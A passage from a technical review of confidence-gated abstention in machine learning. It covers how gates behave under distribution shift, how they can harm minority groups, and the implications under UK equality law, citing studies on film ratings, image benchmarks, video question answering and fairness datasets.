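Its AUROC for telling exceptions from ordinary cases was 0.70 to 0.71 on the training data. On the test data, it fell to 0.624 for later ratings, 0.613 for new users and 0.606 for new films. The share of ratings that counted as exceptions roughly tripled, from 5% to between 14% and 16%.

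Doku concludes that exceptions are not a stable category, because a large error last year need not mean a large error this year. That may be true, but the experiment can't separate it from ordinary overfitting. The factorisation model had already been fitted to the training ratings, so its errors on them were bound to be smaller than on new ratings, even ones by the same people in the same week. Both the cutoff for an exception and the classifier's training labels came from those training errors. The experiment lacks a fourth split that holds out ratings at random, which would show how much of the decline happens without any shift.

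The predicted-error signal in the previous comparison is similar to the exception classifier, since both are logistic regressions trained to recognise large errors. It cut the error on the later ratings from 1.027 to 1.016, while counts raised it to 1.035. A gate can gain something even from a classifier with a poor AUROC of 0.62.

### How far the film ratings support the distinction

The evidence that gating fails under contextual uncertainty comes from one split of one small dataset, a limit that Doku acknowledges. The differences are small and have no confidence intervals. The random column gives a rough idea of the noise, since the error varied between 1.024 and 1.028 when ratings were withheld at random. The rise from 1.021 to 1.035 under count-based gating is much larger than that variation and is probably real. A rise of 0.002, like the one in the ensemble's curve between 15% and 20%,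 could easily be chance.

Doku's main summary measure is the number of violations, which are steps at which the error rises as more cases are withheld. On the later ratings, counts and random abstention each had three violations in five steps. This tie is weak support for Doku's inference that counts carry no information about drift, because random abstention should produce two or three rises in five steps by luck. Its rises were between 0.001 and 0.003, while the two largest under counts were 0.007 and 0.006. The number of violations doesn't reflect this difference, since it gives a rise of 0.007 the same weight as the rise of 0.0001 for new films.

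The recommended check on rank alignment does no better. The rank correlation between counts and accuracy was 0.061 for new users, 0.015 for new films and 0.043 for later ratings. The inversion zone was large for later ratings and almost absent for new films. An operator who accepted any correlation above 0.03 would therefore have deployed the gate for later ratings, where it was harmful, and rejected it for new films, where it was harmless.

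The hospital stays add less support than they seem to. Doku infers that structural uncertainty dominates there mainly because accuracy rose at every threshold, then uses that dominance to explain the rise. A more direct test found that measures of data density, such as the number of diagnosis codes in a file, explained 2.4% of the variation in confidence, while demographics and type of admission explained 0.7%, leaving nearly all of it unexplained. The test also concerned confidence rather than errors, so it can't show why the software was wrong.

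Before deployment, it seems useful to ask whether errors come mainly from missing data or from a changing world. A film service that is inaccurate mostly for new users has good reason to try rating counts first as its confidence measure. A service whose users have long histories should test whether the count still separates accurate from inaccurate predictions on recent ratings. If it doesn't, an ensemble is a sensible alternative.

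### Damaged photographs and a new hospital

A system can also receive inputs unlike its training data, even if the right answers have not changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the set of categories stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats has to recognise paintings of cats. A change in the mix of patient groups is also a covariate shift, and the next section covers its consequences for each group.

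Rabanser and Papernot ran three experiments on such shifts. One used an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, which they sheared, rotated by 30 degrees or moved sideways after training the classifier. Another used CIFAR-10C, a collection of small photographs damaged in 15 ways, including blur, snow and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The third used Camelyon17, in which a classifier looks for cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

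In all three, the curve of accuracy against coverage fell further below the ceiling as the shift grew stronger. This can happen with the crescents because a classifier tends to be most confident about points far from the boundary between its two classes. Rotating the data can carry a point from one crescent deep into the region the classifier assigns to the other. The classifier then mislabels the point with high confidence, so the error remains even under a stricter threshold.

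Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs after a shift. But the gap to the ceiling would widen even if the confidence score sorted cases as well as before, because the gap depends on overall accuracy. For a score that orders cases at random, the average gap is −a × ln(a), where a is the overall accuracy. This is 0.05 for a classifier that is right 95% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 70% of the time, although the score is equally uninformative in both cases. A wider gap after a shift therefore means that the gated system got worse, but its ranking may not have.

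### Near past mistakes or near past successes

To separate ranking from accuracy, Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use Cattelan and Silva's normalised gap, where lower is better and a random order scores 1. They also propose confidence scores designed for covariate shift, based on a result from the theory of statistical tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Applied to a confidence gate, the lemma implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio

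s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c(x) is the density of cases like x among right decisions and p_w(x) is their density among wrong ones. Of all the gates that withhold a given share of the right decisions, the one that uses this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

The ratio is a constant multiple of the odds that the decision is right, so it puts cases in the same order as the true probability of being right. The lemma doesn't make that probability any easier to estimate. Heng and Soh estimate the two densities by measuring distances between cases in a network's internal features:

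1. Run the classifier on labelled training cases and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. For a new case, find the nearest few dozen cases in each group and average the logarithms of the distances to them.
3. Subtract the average for the right group from the average for the wrong group.

If a new case is typically at distance 2 from past successes and 4 from past mistakes, its score is ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. If the distances are reversed, the score is about −0.69. A measure of familiarity, such as the distance to the nearest training cases of any kind, would give both cases the same score.

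The method is provably the best possible only if the two densities describe the cases the system meets in use. Heng and Soh estimate them from the original training data, so they have to assume that the classifier still makes mistakes in the same regions as before.

They tested the scores on product reviews, ImageNet photographs, and mixtures of these photographs with sketches, artistic renditions or damaged images. The table gives the normalised gap for shifted data, averaged over several test sets for the image models. "Distance contrast" is the better of two versions of the method above, one using nearest neighbours and the other using bell-curve models of the two groups.

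| Classifier | Highest probability | Lead over runner-up | Distance contrast | Lead and contrast combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 0.387 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.163 |
| EVA (large image model) | 0.264 | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 (older image model) | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.380 | 0.195 |
| DistilBERT (reviews) | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.394 |

The combined score was better than either of its parts in every row, but most of the improvement over the highest probability came from the top class's lead over the runner-up. Liang and colleagues proposed this simple score, which needs no training data, in a 2024 study of classifiers on shifted data. Adding the distance contrast to the lead reduced the gap by 0.037 for CLIP and by 0.012 to 0.016 for the others. On ResNet-50, the contrast alone was far worse than the highest probability.

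The mixed test sets also make sorting easier in one respect. The classifier gets more of the badly damaged photographs wrong than the clean ones, so a score can do well just by ranking the damaged ones lower. The normalised gap of CLIP's highest probability was lower on the mixture with damaged images (0.328) than on clean ImageNet alone (0.542). A hospital where every slide comes from a new scanner would not get this benefit.

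The error rate can also rise when the score still sorts inputs well. With CLIP and the combined score, the normalised gap was about the same on clean images (0.187) as on the mixture of clean and damaged images (0.175). But the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 4.0% to 11.3%. An operator with a target error rate would have to raise the threshold, and would need labelled examples of the new inputs to know how far.

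Contrasting past successes with past mistakes appears essential. Without that contrast, distance to the nearest training images gave CLIP a normalised gap of 0.474, worse than using the highest probability. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found something similar using a simpler measure, the distance from an image to the centre of the correctly classified images of its predicted class. The experiments used only clean CIFAR-10 photographs, and Gogulapati makes no claim about distribution shift.

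The classifier labeled 92.92% of the test images correctly. A confidence score that combined its highest probability with the entropy of its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.9235 for separating correct answers from errors. Adding distance to the combination lowered this to 0.8814. The 5,000 images with the highest confidence included 8 errors when scored by entropy alone and 34 when scored by the combination with distance. Gogulapati trained a single network, so another run might give different figures, but chance variation in the choice of test images is too small to explain the difference.

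A distance score can reduce accuracy when there is no shift, even if it helps after one. A system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs could therefore lose more than it gains by adding the score.

### When two thirds of the evidence disappears

Inputs can also become less informative without looking unusual. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames of each video and stated its confidence in each answer. Ortiz then asked the same questions with only 6 frames.

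With all the frames, the gate worked well. The model's error rate fell from 23.6% when it answered nearly all the questions to 9.4% when a stricter threshold cut coverage to 63.7%. Its confidence was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.018. With a third of the frames, median confidence was still 0.9. A second confidence measure, based on the probabilities the model gave the answer options, behaved the same way.

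When the evidence got weaker, the gate withheld about 30 more questions at the same threshold, as it should. Coverage dropped from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate on the answered questions stayed at about 9%. The gate therefore worked better than Ortiz's conclusion that confidence does not track how much information is available would suggest.

The unchanged median is also weak evidence, because 100 of the 300 questions asked about things visible in a single frame. Six frames may be plenty for those, so there was no reason to expect the model's confidence in them to fall. The other 200 asked about the order and causes of events, which can be impossible to see when frames are missing. Comparing confidence with accuracy on each type of question would be a fairer test.

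Ortiz proposes capping the confidence in each answer at what the evidence can support, a limit called the warrant. If the video frames that show which of two people arrived first are missing, no answer about who arrived first should get a confidence of 0.9, whatever confidence the model reports. The warrant is difficult to estimate, and Ortiz leaves a working version for later.

### Guarantees from unlabelled cases

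When a clinic moves its software to a new hospital, it usually has many of the new patients' files long before anyone has checked the right pathway for them. These unlabelled files can be enough for a guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies software that imitates an expert through a sequence of decisions, such as steering a car, and can stop at any point. It extends a framework that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020 for single decisions.

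The software learns from labelled examples in the old setting and unlabelled examples from the new one. The guarantee has two parts. In the old setting, the software rarely stops. In the new setting, its costs up to the point where it stops are at most slightly higher than the expert's, however much the inputs have changed. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the method works as follows:

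1. Keep every candidate rule that matches the expert on all the labelled old cases.
2. Choose any one of these rules to act on.
3. Use the unlabelled new cases to choose a small set of the other surviving rules as validators.
4. Act while all the validators agree with the chosen rule, and stop at the first disagreement.

Suppose all the clinic's past patients were under 65. Two candidate rules fit their files equally well: one sends everyone with a certain diagnosis to pathway A, and the other does the same except that it sends patients over 65 to pathway B. If the new hospital has many older patients, its unlabelled files show that the rules disagree on real cases. The second rule then becomes a validator, and the software withholds decisions on those files.

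El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy is to answer only when all surviving rules agree, which can force a system to abstain on every case. Goel and colleagues prove that a few validators are enough, which gives the system fewer reasons to abstain. If the validators are allowed to miss a disagreement with any given rule on an average of 5% of the new sequences, each set needs at most 20 validators, however many candidate rules there are.

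With a million candidate rules, the bound requires about two million labelled and two million unlabelled sequences to keep both the stopping rate in the old setting and the extra loss in the new one below 10%, with 95% certainty. The extra loss is measured as a share of the highest possible loss for a sequence. These sample sizes are for the worst case, and a real system may need far fewer sequences.

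The software may stop much more often in the new setting, because the guarantee on stopping covers only the old one. For single decisions, the share withheld in the new setting is at most the share withheld in the old one plus the total variation distance between the settings, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of cases. If the rule withholds decisions on 5% of the old hospital's files and the distance is 0.4, it may withhold decisions on up to 45% of the new hospital's files. If the two hospitals have no kind of file in common, it may withhold every decision at the new one. No method can avoid this in general, because labelled cases from one setting don't determine the right action in situations that never arose there.

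The main results also assume that the expert would act the same way in both settings. Goel and colleagues allow the experts to differ too, but their guarantee weakens as the difference grows. Suppose the new hospital treats the same kinds of patient as the old one but has changed the pathway for one diagnosis. Its unlabelled files look like the old ones, the validators agree with the chosen rule, and the software sends patients with that diagnosis down the old pathway with no sign of error. This is contextual uncertainty in Doku's sense, and only newly labelled cases can reveal it.

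## When the average improves and a group does worse

Suppose the clinic's software scores 1,000 patient files, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The groups could be men and women, or patients with long records and patients who have just moved to the area. The clinic picks a threshold, and 580 files pass it.

| Group | Files | Right with no gate | Files above the threshold | Right above the threshold |
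| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 800 | 690 (86.3%) | 500 (62.5%) | 480 (96.0%) |
| B | 200 | 90 (45.0%) | 80 (40.0%) | 24 (30.0%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 780 (78.0%) | 580 (58.0%) | 504 (86.9%) |

With the gate, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 86.9%, but accuracy in group B falls from 45% to 30%. The software also decides only 40% of group B's files, compared with 62.5% of group A's. A clinic that looks only at the bottom row will conclude that the gate works.

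Group accuracy and group coverage are the selective accuracy SA(t) and the coverage φ(t) calculated within one group. Low group accuracy harms the patients whom the software sends to the wrong pathway. Low group coverage leaves more of a group's patients to the fallback, which may be slower or worse. Either harm can occur alone. For example, a gate could be right on 95% of the files it acts on in each group, but act on 60% of group A's files and 10% of group B's.

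Low coverage of a group can also raise average accuracy if the software is less accurate on that group. Group B supplies 20% of all files but only 14% of the files the software decides. If accuracy had stayed at 86.3% in group A and 45% in group B, this change in the mix alone would have raised overall accuracy to 80.6%. So 2.6 of the 8.9 percentage points gained come from deciding fewer of group B's files rather than from higher accuracy within either group.

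Group B's accuracy falls because wrong decisions about the group tend to score higher than right ones. The gate lets through 27% of the right decisions about group B and 51% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% and 18% for group A. The software would have been right on 55% of the group B files that the gate withheld, but it was right on only 30% of those it decided.

### Five datasets with a misleading cue

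Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They chose five datasets on which earlier research had shown that models rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In the CelebA photographs, for example, most blond people are women, so a model predicting hair color can rely on gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, and such a model tends to get them wrong.

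Each combination of correct answer and cue was a group, and ordinary models were trained without group labels. The table shows what happened to the group with the lowest initial accuracy as the threshold rose.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Is the person's hair blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Rose at times, fell at times |
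| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Rose at times, fell at times |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Rose at times, fell at times |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In the X-ray data, the worst group tends to be patients who have fluid around the lung but no device. Doctors treat the fluid with a chest drain, so patients without a device may be the untreated ones, whom a hospital most needs to find.

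A gate can widen the accuracy gap between groups while improving accuracy in every group, as it did on MultiNLI. When the model answered half of the questions instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst.

Jones and colleagues got similar results when they replaced softmax confidence with a score based on how much the model's answer varied when they switched off random parts of the network. These datasets show what can happen when a cue misleads, but not how often it happens. For CheXpert-device, the researchers even resampled the training data so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases.

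### A gate that sorts every group equally well

A group with low initial accuracy will usually still have low accuracy after a gate is applied. To separate that starting disadvantage from the gate's effect, Jones and colleagues compared each gate with a group-agnostic reference. The reference keeps as many right and as many wrong decisions as the real gate, but picks them at random from all the right and all the wrong decisions, regardless of group.

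In the opening example, the gate keeps 504 of 780 right decisions (64.6%) and 76 of 220 wrong ones (34.5%). The reference keeps the same shares within each group. For group B, that means about 58 right decisions and 38 wrong ones, an accuracy of 60.5%. The real gate's accuracy on group B is 30%, about half the reference accuracy, because the score sorts the group's files badly.

Nobody could deploy the reference as a gate, because it requires knowing which decisions are right. It also covers the groups unequally, acting on 48% of group B's files and 60% of group A's, because it withholds more wrong decisions than right ones and group B has a larger share of wrong ones.

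On the worst groups, the real gates did substantially worse than their references. Jones and colleagues proved a condition that a gate must meet to do at least as well as its reference on the worst group at every threshold, when accuracy without abstention is above 50% in every group. Let e be a group's error rate without abstention, and k the density of its cases at zero confidence, where the model is guessing between two answers. The condition is:

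k(other groups) / k(worst group) ≤ e(other groups) / e(worst group)

Raising the threshold slightly above zero withholds only these coin-flip cases, half of which are right. The reference removes the same proportion of errors from every group. To keep up, the worst group needs at least as many coin-flip cases per error as the others have. If its error rate is 35% and the others' is 10%, coin-flip cases must be at least 3.5 times as common in that group as in the others. A group whose errors are made with high confidence will have too few coin-flip cases to meet this requirement.

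The bell curves used earlier for the margin theorem show how the gap arises. Suppose the worst group makes up a fifth of all cases and its margins are centred at 0.5, while everyone else's are centred at 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold of 1 | Worst group | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with no gate | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy with the gate | 82.2% | 99.1% |
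| Coverage | 37.5% | 69.8% |

The worst group's accuracy rises by 13 points, but the reference would have raised it to 90.7%. Jones and colleagues proved that whenever two groups have log-concave margin distributions of the same shape, with one shifted below the other, the lower group does no better than its reference at any threshold. The margins in the X-ray data appeared to roughly fit this pattern.

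### Training for the worst group

The damage grows with the gap in initial accuracy, so Jones and colleagues tried to close that gap first. They trained the model with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which reduces the highest average loss of any group instead of the average loss over all cases. They did not change the gate.

With these models, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as the reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Two MultiNLI groups lost accuracy when the model answered only about 20% of questions, but by then it answered fewer than 1% of the questions in those groups. The researchers read the 20 most confident answers from the two groups and found that 17 had the wrong reference label.

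Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, though not for new cases. A hospital may not record the attribute that matters, or may not know which one it is. Groups with equal accuracy when the model decides every case may still be treated unequally once it can abstain. In these experiments, group DRO happened to make the groups' whole margin distributions more alike, but its training objective does not require this.

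### The same birds and newer models

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, also tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, on Waterbirds. All three models classify photographs by matching them to text descriptions. The researchers did not retrain them, so training on the bird photographs did not affect the results.

The experiment used two confidence scores. One is the top class's lead over the runner-up, the simple score that did well under distribution shift. The other is the highest logit, which measures how strongly the photograph matches its best description. The descriptions were either the plain words "waterbird" and "landbird" or the names of 200 species. The table gives the error rates for OpenAI's CLIP, first over all answered photographs and then for the group with the most errors.

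| Descriptions | Score | About 90% answered | About 80% answered | About 70% answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain words | Lead | 27.9%, 57.2% | 26.0%, 58.9% | 24.6%, 60.8% |
| Plain words | Highest logit | 27.5%, 52.5% | 26.7%, 51.2% | 25.9%, 50.4% |
| Species names | Lead | 12.6%, 30.6% | 9.8%, 28.1% | 6.9%, 24.0% |
| Species names | Highest logit | 13.9%, 27.6% | 12.2%, 26.1% | 10.2%, 22.8% |

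With plain words and the lead as the confidence measure, the overall error rate fell at each step while the worst group's rose. The other two models showed the same pattern. With species names, the same gate helped the worst group on the same photographs. The worst group's error rate was above 50% with plain words and well below 50% with species names, and the margin theorem puts the turning point at 50%.

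Coverage was also uneven across groups. Sahoo and colleagues measure the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-covered group. The gap is 18 points in the opening example. With species names and a target of 80% coverage, the lead gave gaps of 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 points on the three models. Using the highest logit instead reduced the gaps to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

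The lead appears to measure both evidence about the bird and agreement between the bird and its background. To test this, the researchers pasted birds onto new backgrounds, keeping each bird's size and position fixed. In the main CLIP test, changing the background type between water and land moved the lead 1.67 times as far as switching to another background of the same type. The ratio for SigLIP was 1.39.

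The highest logit isn't the fairer score in general. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. With OpenAI's CLIP it didn't narrow the coverage gap either. With the lead, reducing coverage there from about 90% to about 70% lowered the worst setting's error rate from 18.0% to 6.6%.

Sahoo and colleagues also proved that group coverage is equal at every threshold if and only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. A random number meets this condition, but a gate that uses one is useless. They therefore mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the lead to see how much of the coverage gap noise could remove and how much it would increase errors. On Waterbirds, the highest logit beat the noisy scores. On NICO++, for OpenAI's CLIP, a noisy version of the lead did at least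 as well as the highest logit on both measures. This comparison is an easy check on any score that spreads abstention more evenly across groups, because a score can do that simply by carrying less information about which decisions are correct.

Their groups are photographic backgrounds, and they warn against treating the results as evidence about people.

### Unequal coverage with and without much disparity

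*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tests language models that infer voters' demographic categories from their names and decline to label some voters. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled about half of nearly 18,000 voters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 90%. For a fair comparison, conventional tools such as pyethnicity labelled the same number of voters as the language model, starting with those they were most confident about.

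Withholding labels made every tool more accurate, and much of the language models' apparent accuracy came from leaving the hard cases unlabeled. But two tools that label the same share of people still label different people, so the study also reports the share of Black voters each tool labels.

Unequal coverage can mislead even if every label is right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 voters are Black, and a tool labels a quarter of the Black voters and half of the others, all correctly. Black voters then make up 50 of the 450 labeled voters, or 11%, although they are 20% of all voters.

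Rabanser and Papernot suggest that an institution might do this on purpose, claiming uncertainty to justify passing over people it would rather not serve.

In other settings, the disparity is small. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict whether a student on Eedi, an online learning platform, will answer the next mathematics question correctly. The researchers ran each model 100 times with random parts switched off and withheld the 20% of predictions that varied most, which they would leave to a teacher. Accuracy on the remaining predictions rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

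| Group | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- |
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| Four levels of student ability | 16–23% |
| School years 5–8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9–11 | 22–29% |

The models treated the genders almost alike and withheld the fewest predictions for the weakest students. The difference between school years was larger. Mitton and colleagues attribute it to harder questions for older students and do not consider it unfair. They say a service would need separate thresholds to have the same abstention rate for every year group.

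Their explanation seems to conflict with their finding that predictions have lower entropy on harder questions because the models can confidently predict failure. The gate used variation between runs rather than entropy, so both could be true. But confident predictions of failure would also explain why the gate withholds so few predictions about weak students, and in that case the low rate would not benefit them much. The figures by gender and school year cover only abstention, so they don't show whether the predictions that passed the gate were equally accurate for each group.

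### Separate thresholds and calibration within groups

One remedy is to give each group its own threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this for a hierarchy of groups supplied by the operator, such as medical questions and, within them, cardiology questions. For each group, it uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit, such as 10%, with high probability. It makes the statistical test for each threshold stricter to account for the number of groups, so that the guarantee holds for all of them at once.

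Guaranteeing an error rate for each group leads to more abstention than using one threshold for everybody. Small groups are affected most, because they have less data to support a guarantee. To certify an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, a single group needs at least 29 labelled answers above the threshold, all of them correct. If the operator certifies ten groups together, each needs at least 51.

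For a new case, the method starts with the most specific certified group and moves to broader ones until the case meets a group's threshold. Suppose cardiology questions need a confidence of 0.9 and medical questions in general need 0.6. Taken literally, the rule lets the model answer a cardiology question at 0.7, because the question fails the first threshold but passes the second. But an operator who wants the 10% limit to hold for all answered cardiology questions would have to withhold that answer.

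Separate thresholds can't fix a score that ranks a group's files backwards. If group B's accuracy in the opening example keeps falling as the threshold rises, the clinic should either decide all of group B's files, at 45% accuracy, or none of them, because withholding only some would lower accuracy on the rest. Lowering group B's threshold until its coverage matches group A's 62.5% would probably still leave the group's accuracy below 45%.

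If scores were calibrated within each group, a threshold of 0.8 would give every group at least 80% accuracy on the files it decides, and raising the threshold could not lower that accuracy for any group. But the average of group B's scores would have to equal its overall accuracy of 45%, so at most 0.45/0.8, or 56%, of its files could score 0.8 or more. Calibration within groups therefore removes the harm from confident errors, but group B could still be harmed by low coverage.

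It also requires someone to specify the groups. Multicalibration, described earlier, covers many overlapping groups at once, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) notes that one of its leading implementations has been tried with only three attributes, which gives 14 to 28 combinations.

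They also tested that implementation on records of a bank's marketing calls, where its decisions were 69.1% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a neural network. This gap is a poor measure of how much accuracy multicalibration loses, because they counted a customer as a buyer whenever the estimated probability exceeded the average purchase rate in the data. If 12% of customers buy, a customer with a calibrated probability of 15% counts as a buyer, and that decision is wrong 85% of the time.

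### Thin evidence and small groups

O'Neill and Costello make a more basic objection, that confidence gates abstain most often on the smallest groups because a careful probability estimate depends on how much data supports it. If K of N similar people had some outcome, and nothing else is known, the standard Bayesian estimate for the next person is (K + 1)/(N + 2). Three out of three gives 0.80, and 300 out of 300 gives 0.997. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 withholds a decision in the first case and acts in the second, although the observed rate is 100% in both.

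Minorities are more likely to be in small groups. O'Neill and Costello sorted the 45,222 people in the Adult income dataset into groups with identical recorded characteristics. Groups of 25 or fewer contained 37% of the non-white people and 9% of the white people.

Their alternative makes one decision for everyone in a cell and tests whether "yes for all" and "no for all" are statistically plausible given the outcomes.

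1. If only one answer is plausible, the classifier gives that answer.
2. If both are plausible, as in a cell where three of six people had the outcome, it chooses answers that keep the totals plausible for all the larger groups that contain the cell.
3. If neither is plausible, as when 51 of 100 people had the outcome, it abstains.

The classifier abstains because the evidence is strong enough to rule out both answers, not because it is weak. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, one group of 126 men has the same recorded history, and 45% of them reoffended within two years. The classifier withholds a decision on all of them, while a decision tree and a neural network both predicted that none would reoffend.

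The share of cases on which the classifier abstained varied widely, from 9.6% of COMPAS defendants and 11.3% of the bank's customers to 50.4% of the people in Adult. On the remaining cases, it was more accurate than the other models on all three datasets. Its accuracy on COMPAS was 77.6%, compared with 68.7% for the neural network.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence because O'Neill and Costello measured them on the same cases the classifier had used to choose its answers. The 5,388 COMPAS defendants fall into 1,485 cells, fewer than four per cell on average, and a method that picks each cell's answer after seeing the outcomes will look accurate on those cases. O'Neill and Costello argue that their method can't overfit in the usual sense, but they leave a test on unseen people to later work. They also borrow from larger groups to handle small cells, which is partly what they criticise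 ordinary models for doing.

A system will withhold more decisions about a minority if its confidence scores reflect how little data it has on that group. The scores of neural networks often don't reflect this, so the system may decide wrongly instead of abstaining. In the datasets of Jones and colleagues, models made too many confident errors on small groups such as blond men.

### Withholding predictions that look unfair

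In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) present IFAC, a system that can withhold a decision because of signs of discrimination as well as low confidence. In their main example, IFAC predicts from census-style data whether someone has a high income.

IFAC first searches past predictions for patterns in which a group gets the unfavourable answer much more often than others with the same relevant characteristics. One such pattern was a low predicted income for Black women in their thirties who work in management. When a new case fits a pattern, IFAC finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, in this case white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with a high income differs by more than 30 percentage points between the two sets, IFAC marks the prediction as unfair. What it does next depends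 on how confident the prediction is.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of unfairness | Keep the prediction | Withhold it |
| Marked as unfair | Withhold it | Reverse it |

The two rows use different thresholds. Lenders and colleagues compared IFAC with an ordinary confidence gate at a target coverage of 80%, using a random forest as the underlying model.

| Income data | No gate | Confidence gate | IFAC |
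| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| Largest difference between groups in false-negative rate | Below 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A false negative here is a high-income person whom the model predicts to have a low income. The confidence gate reduced this error for white men and increased it for other groups, and the largest difference was between white men and Black women. IFAC halved that difference but lost three of the five points of accuracy the gate had gained. On Wisconsin court records, where the task was to predict reoffending, IFAC and the confidence gate were both 65% accurate, and IFAC had a weaker effect on group differences.

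Reversing predictions is the most questionable step in IFAC. Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both uncertain and unfair is probably wrong. But a calibrated yes-or-no prediction with a confidence of 0.55 is right 55% of the time, so reversing it lowers the chance of being right to 45%. In their main setting, IFAC reverses predictions only when withholding all those marked as unfair would take coverage below the target. When it was allowed to withhold fewer of them, it reversed more, which narrowed the differences between groups but lowered accuracy further.

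A prediction can also look unfair but be accurate. If employers pay Black women less for the same work, an accurate model will predict lower pay for them. For this reason, IFAC shows the reviewer the comparison behind each rejected prediction. In one example, many of the similar white men had more education and longer working hours than the woman, so a reviewer might keep the low prediction. In another, the men matched the woman on both, so a reviewer might change it. Lenders and colleagues did not test whether reviewers make better decisions with these explanations.

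### Neutral thresholds in UK equality law

A threshold that treats every score alike can still break the law. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse this problem under UK law for two hypothetical systems that predict loan defaults and reoffending. In both, a person makes every decision. When the model is uncertain, the system either hides its prediction, which they call selective abstention, or shows it with a yellow warning flag, which they call selective friction. With a confidence gate, the software acts alone on the confident cases, but the threshold raises much the same legal question.

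The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating people less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, nothing can justify it. Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, although they regard the point as open. UK courts have generally required a very close match between a criterion and a characteristic, like the one between pregnancy and sex, while uncertainty depends on many things, including data quality and model fit.

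Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. It has three parts:

1. An institution applies the same provision, criterion or practice to everyone. The threshold is one.
2. The rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Borrowers from under-represented groups often have thin or noisy credit histories, so a lender's model is uncertain about them more often. They then go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they get.
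3. The institution cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Reducing wrongful refusals is plausibly a legitimate aim, but withholding predictions must serve that aim, so the lender needs evidence that its staff decide the uncertain cases better without the model. The lender must also consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as the recalibration, group thresholds and warnings that Sargeant and colleagues list. The claim against the lender is stronger if the disparity comes from miscalibration that the lender could have corrected.

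Group thresholds may be riskier than this list suggests. A threshold that explicitly depends on a person's race or sex looks much closer to direct discrimination, as Sargeant and colleagues define it, than a single threshold does.

The Act would probably not cover the difference between school years in the mathematics study, because it does not protect people under 18 from age discrimination in services.

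Public bodies, unlike private lenders, have a further duty to consider equality before they act. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. On this reasoning, a police force that buys a risk model without asking how well it is calibrated for each group may already be in breach.

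Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning flag to hiding the prediction. With a flag, everyone goes through the same process, and the decision-maker keeps information that may help even when it is uncertain. This makes a flag easier to defend as proportionate.

The same people would still be flagged. In the opening example, 60% of group B's files would be flagged, compared with 37.5% of group A's. Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned that a lender will see the flag and refuse a loan to an applicant the model tentatively rates as low risk. If lenders do this more often to one group, the flag harms the people it should protect. Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether flags improve decisions, and call for studies of whether people override flagged predictions at different rates for different groups.

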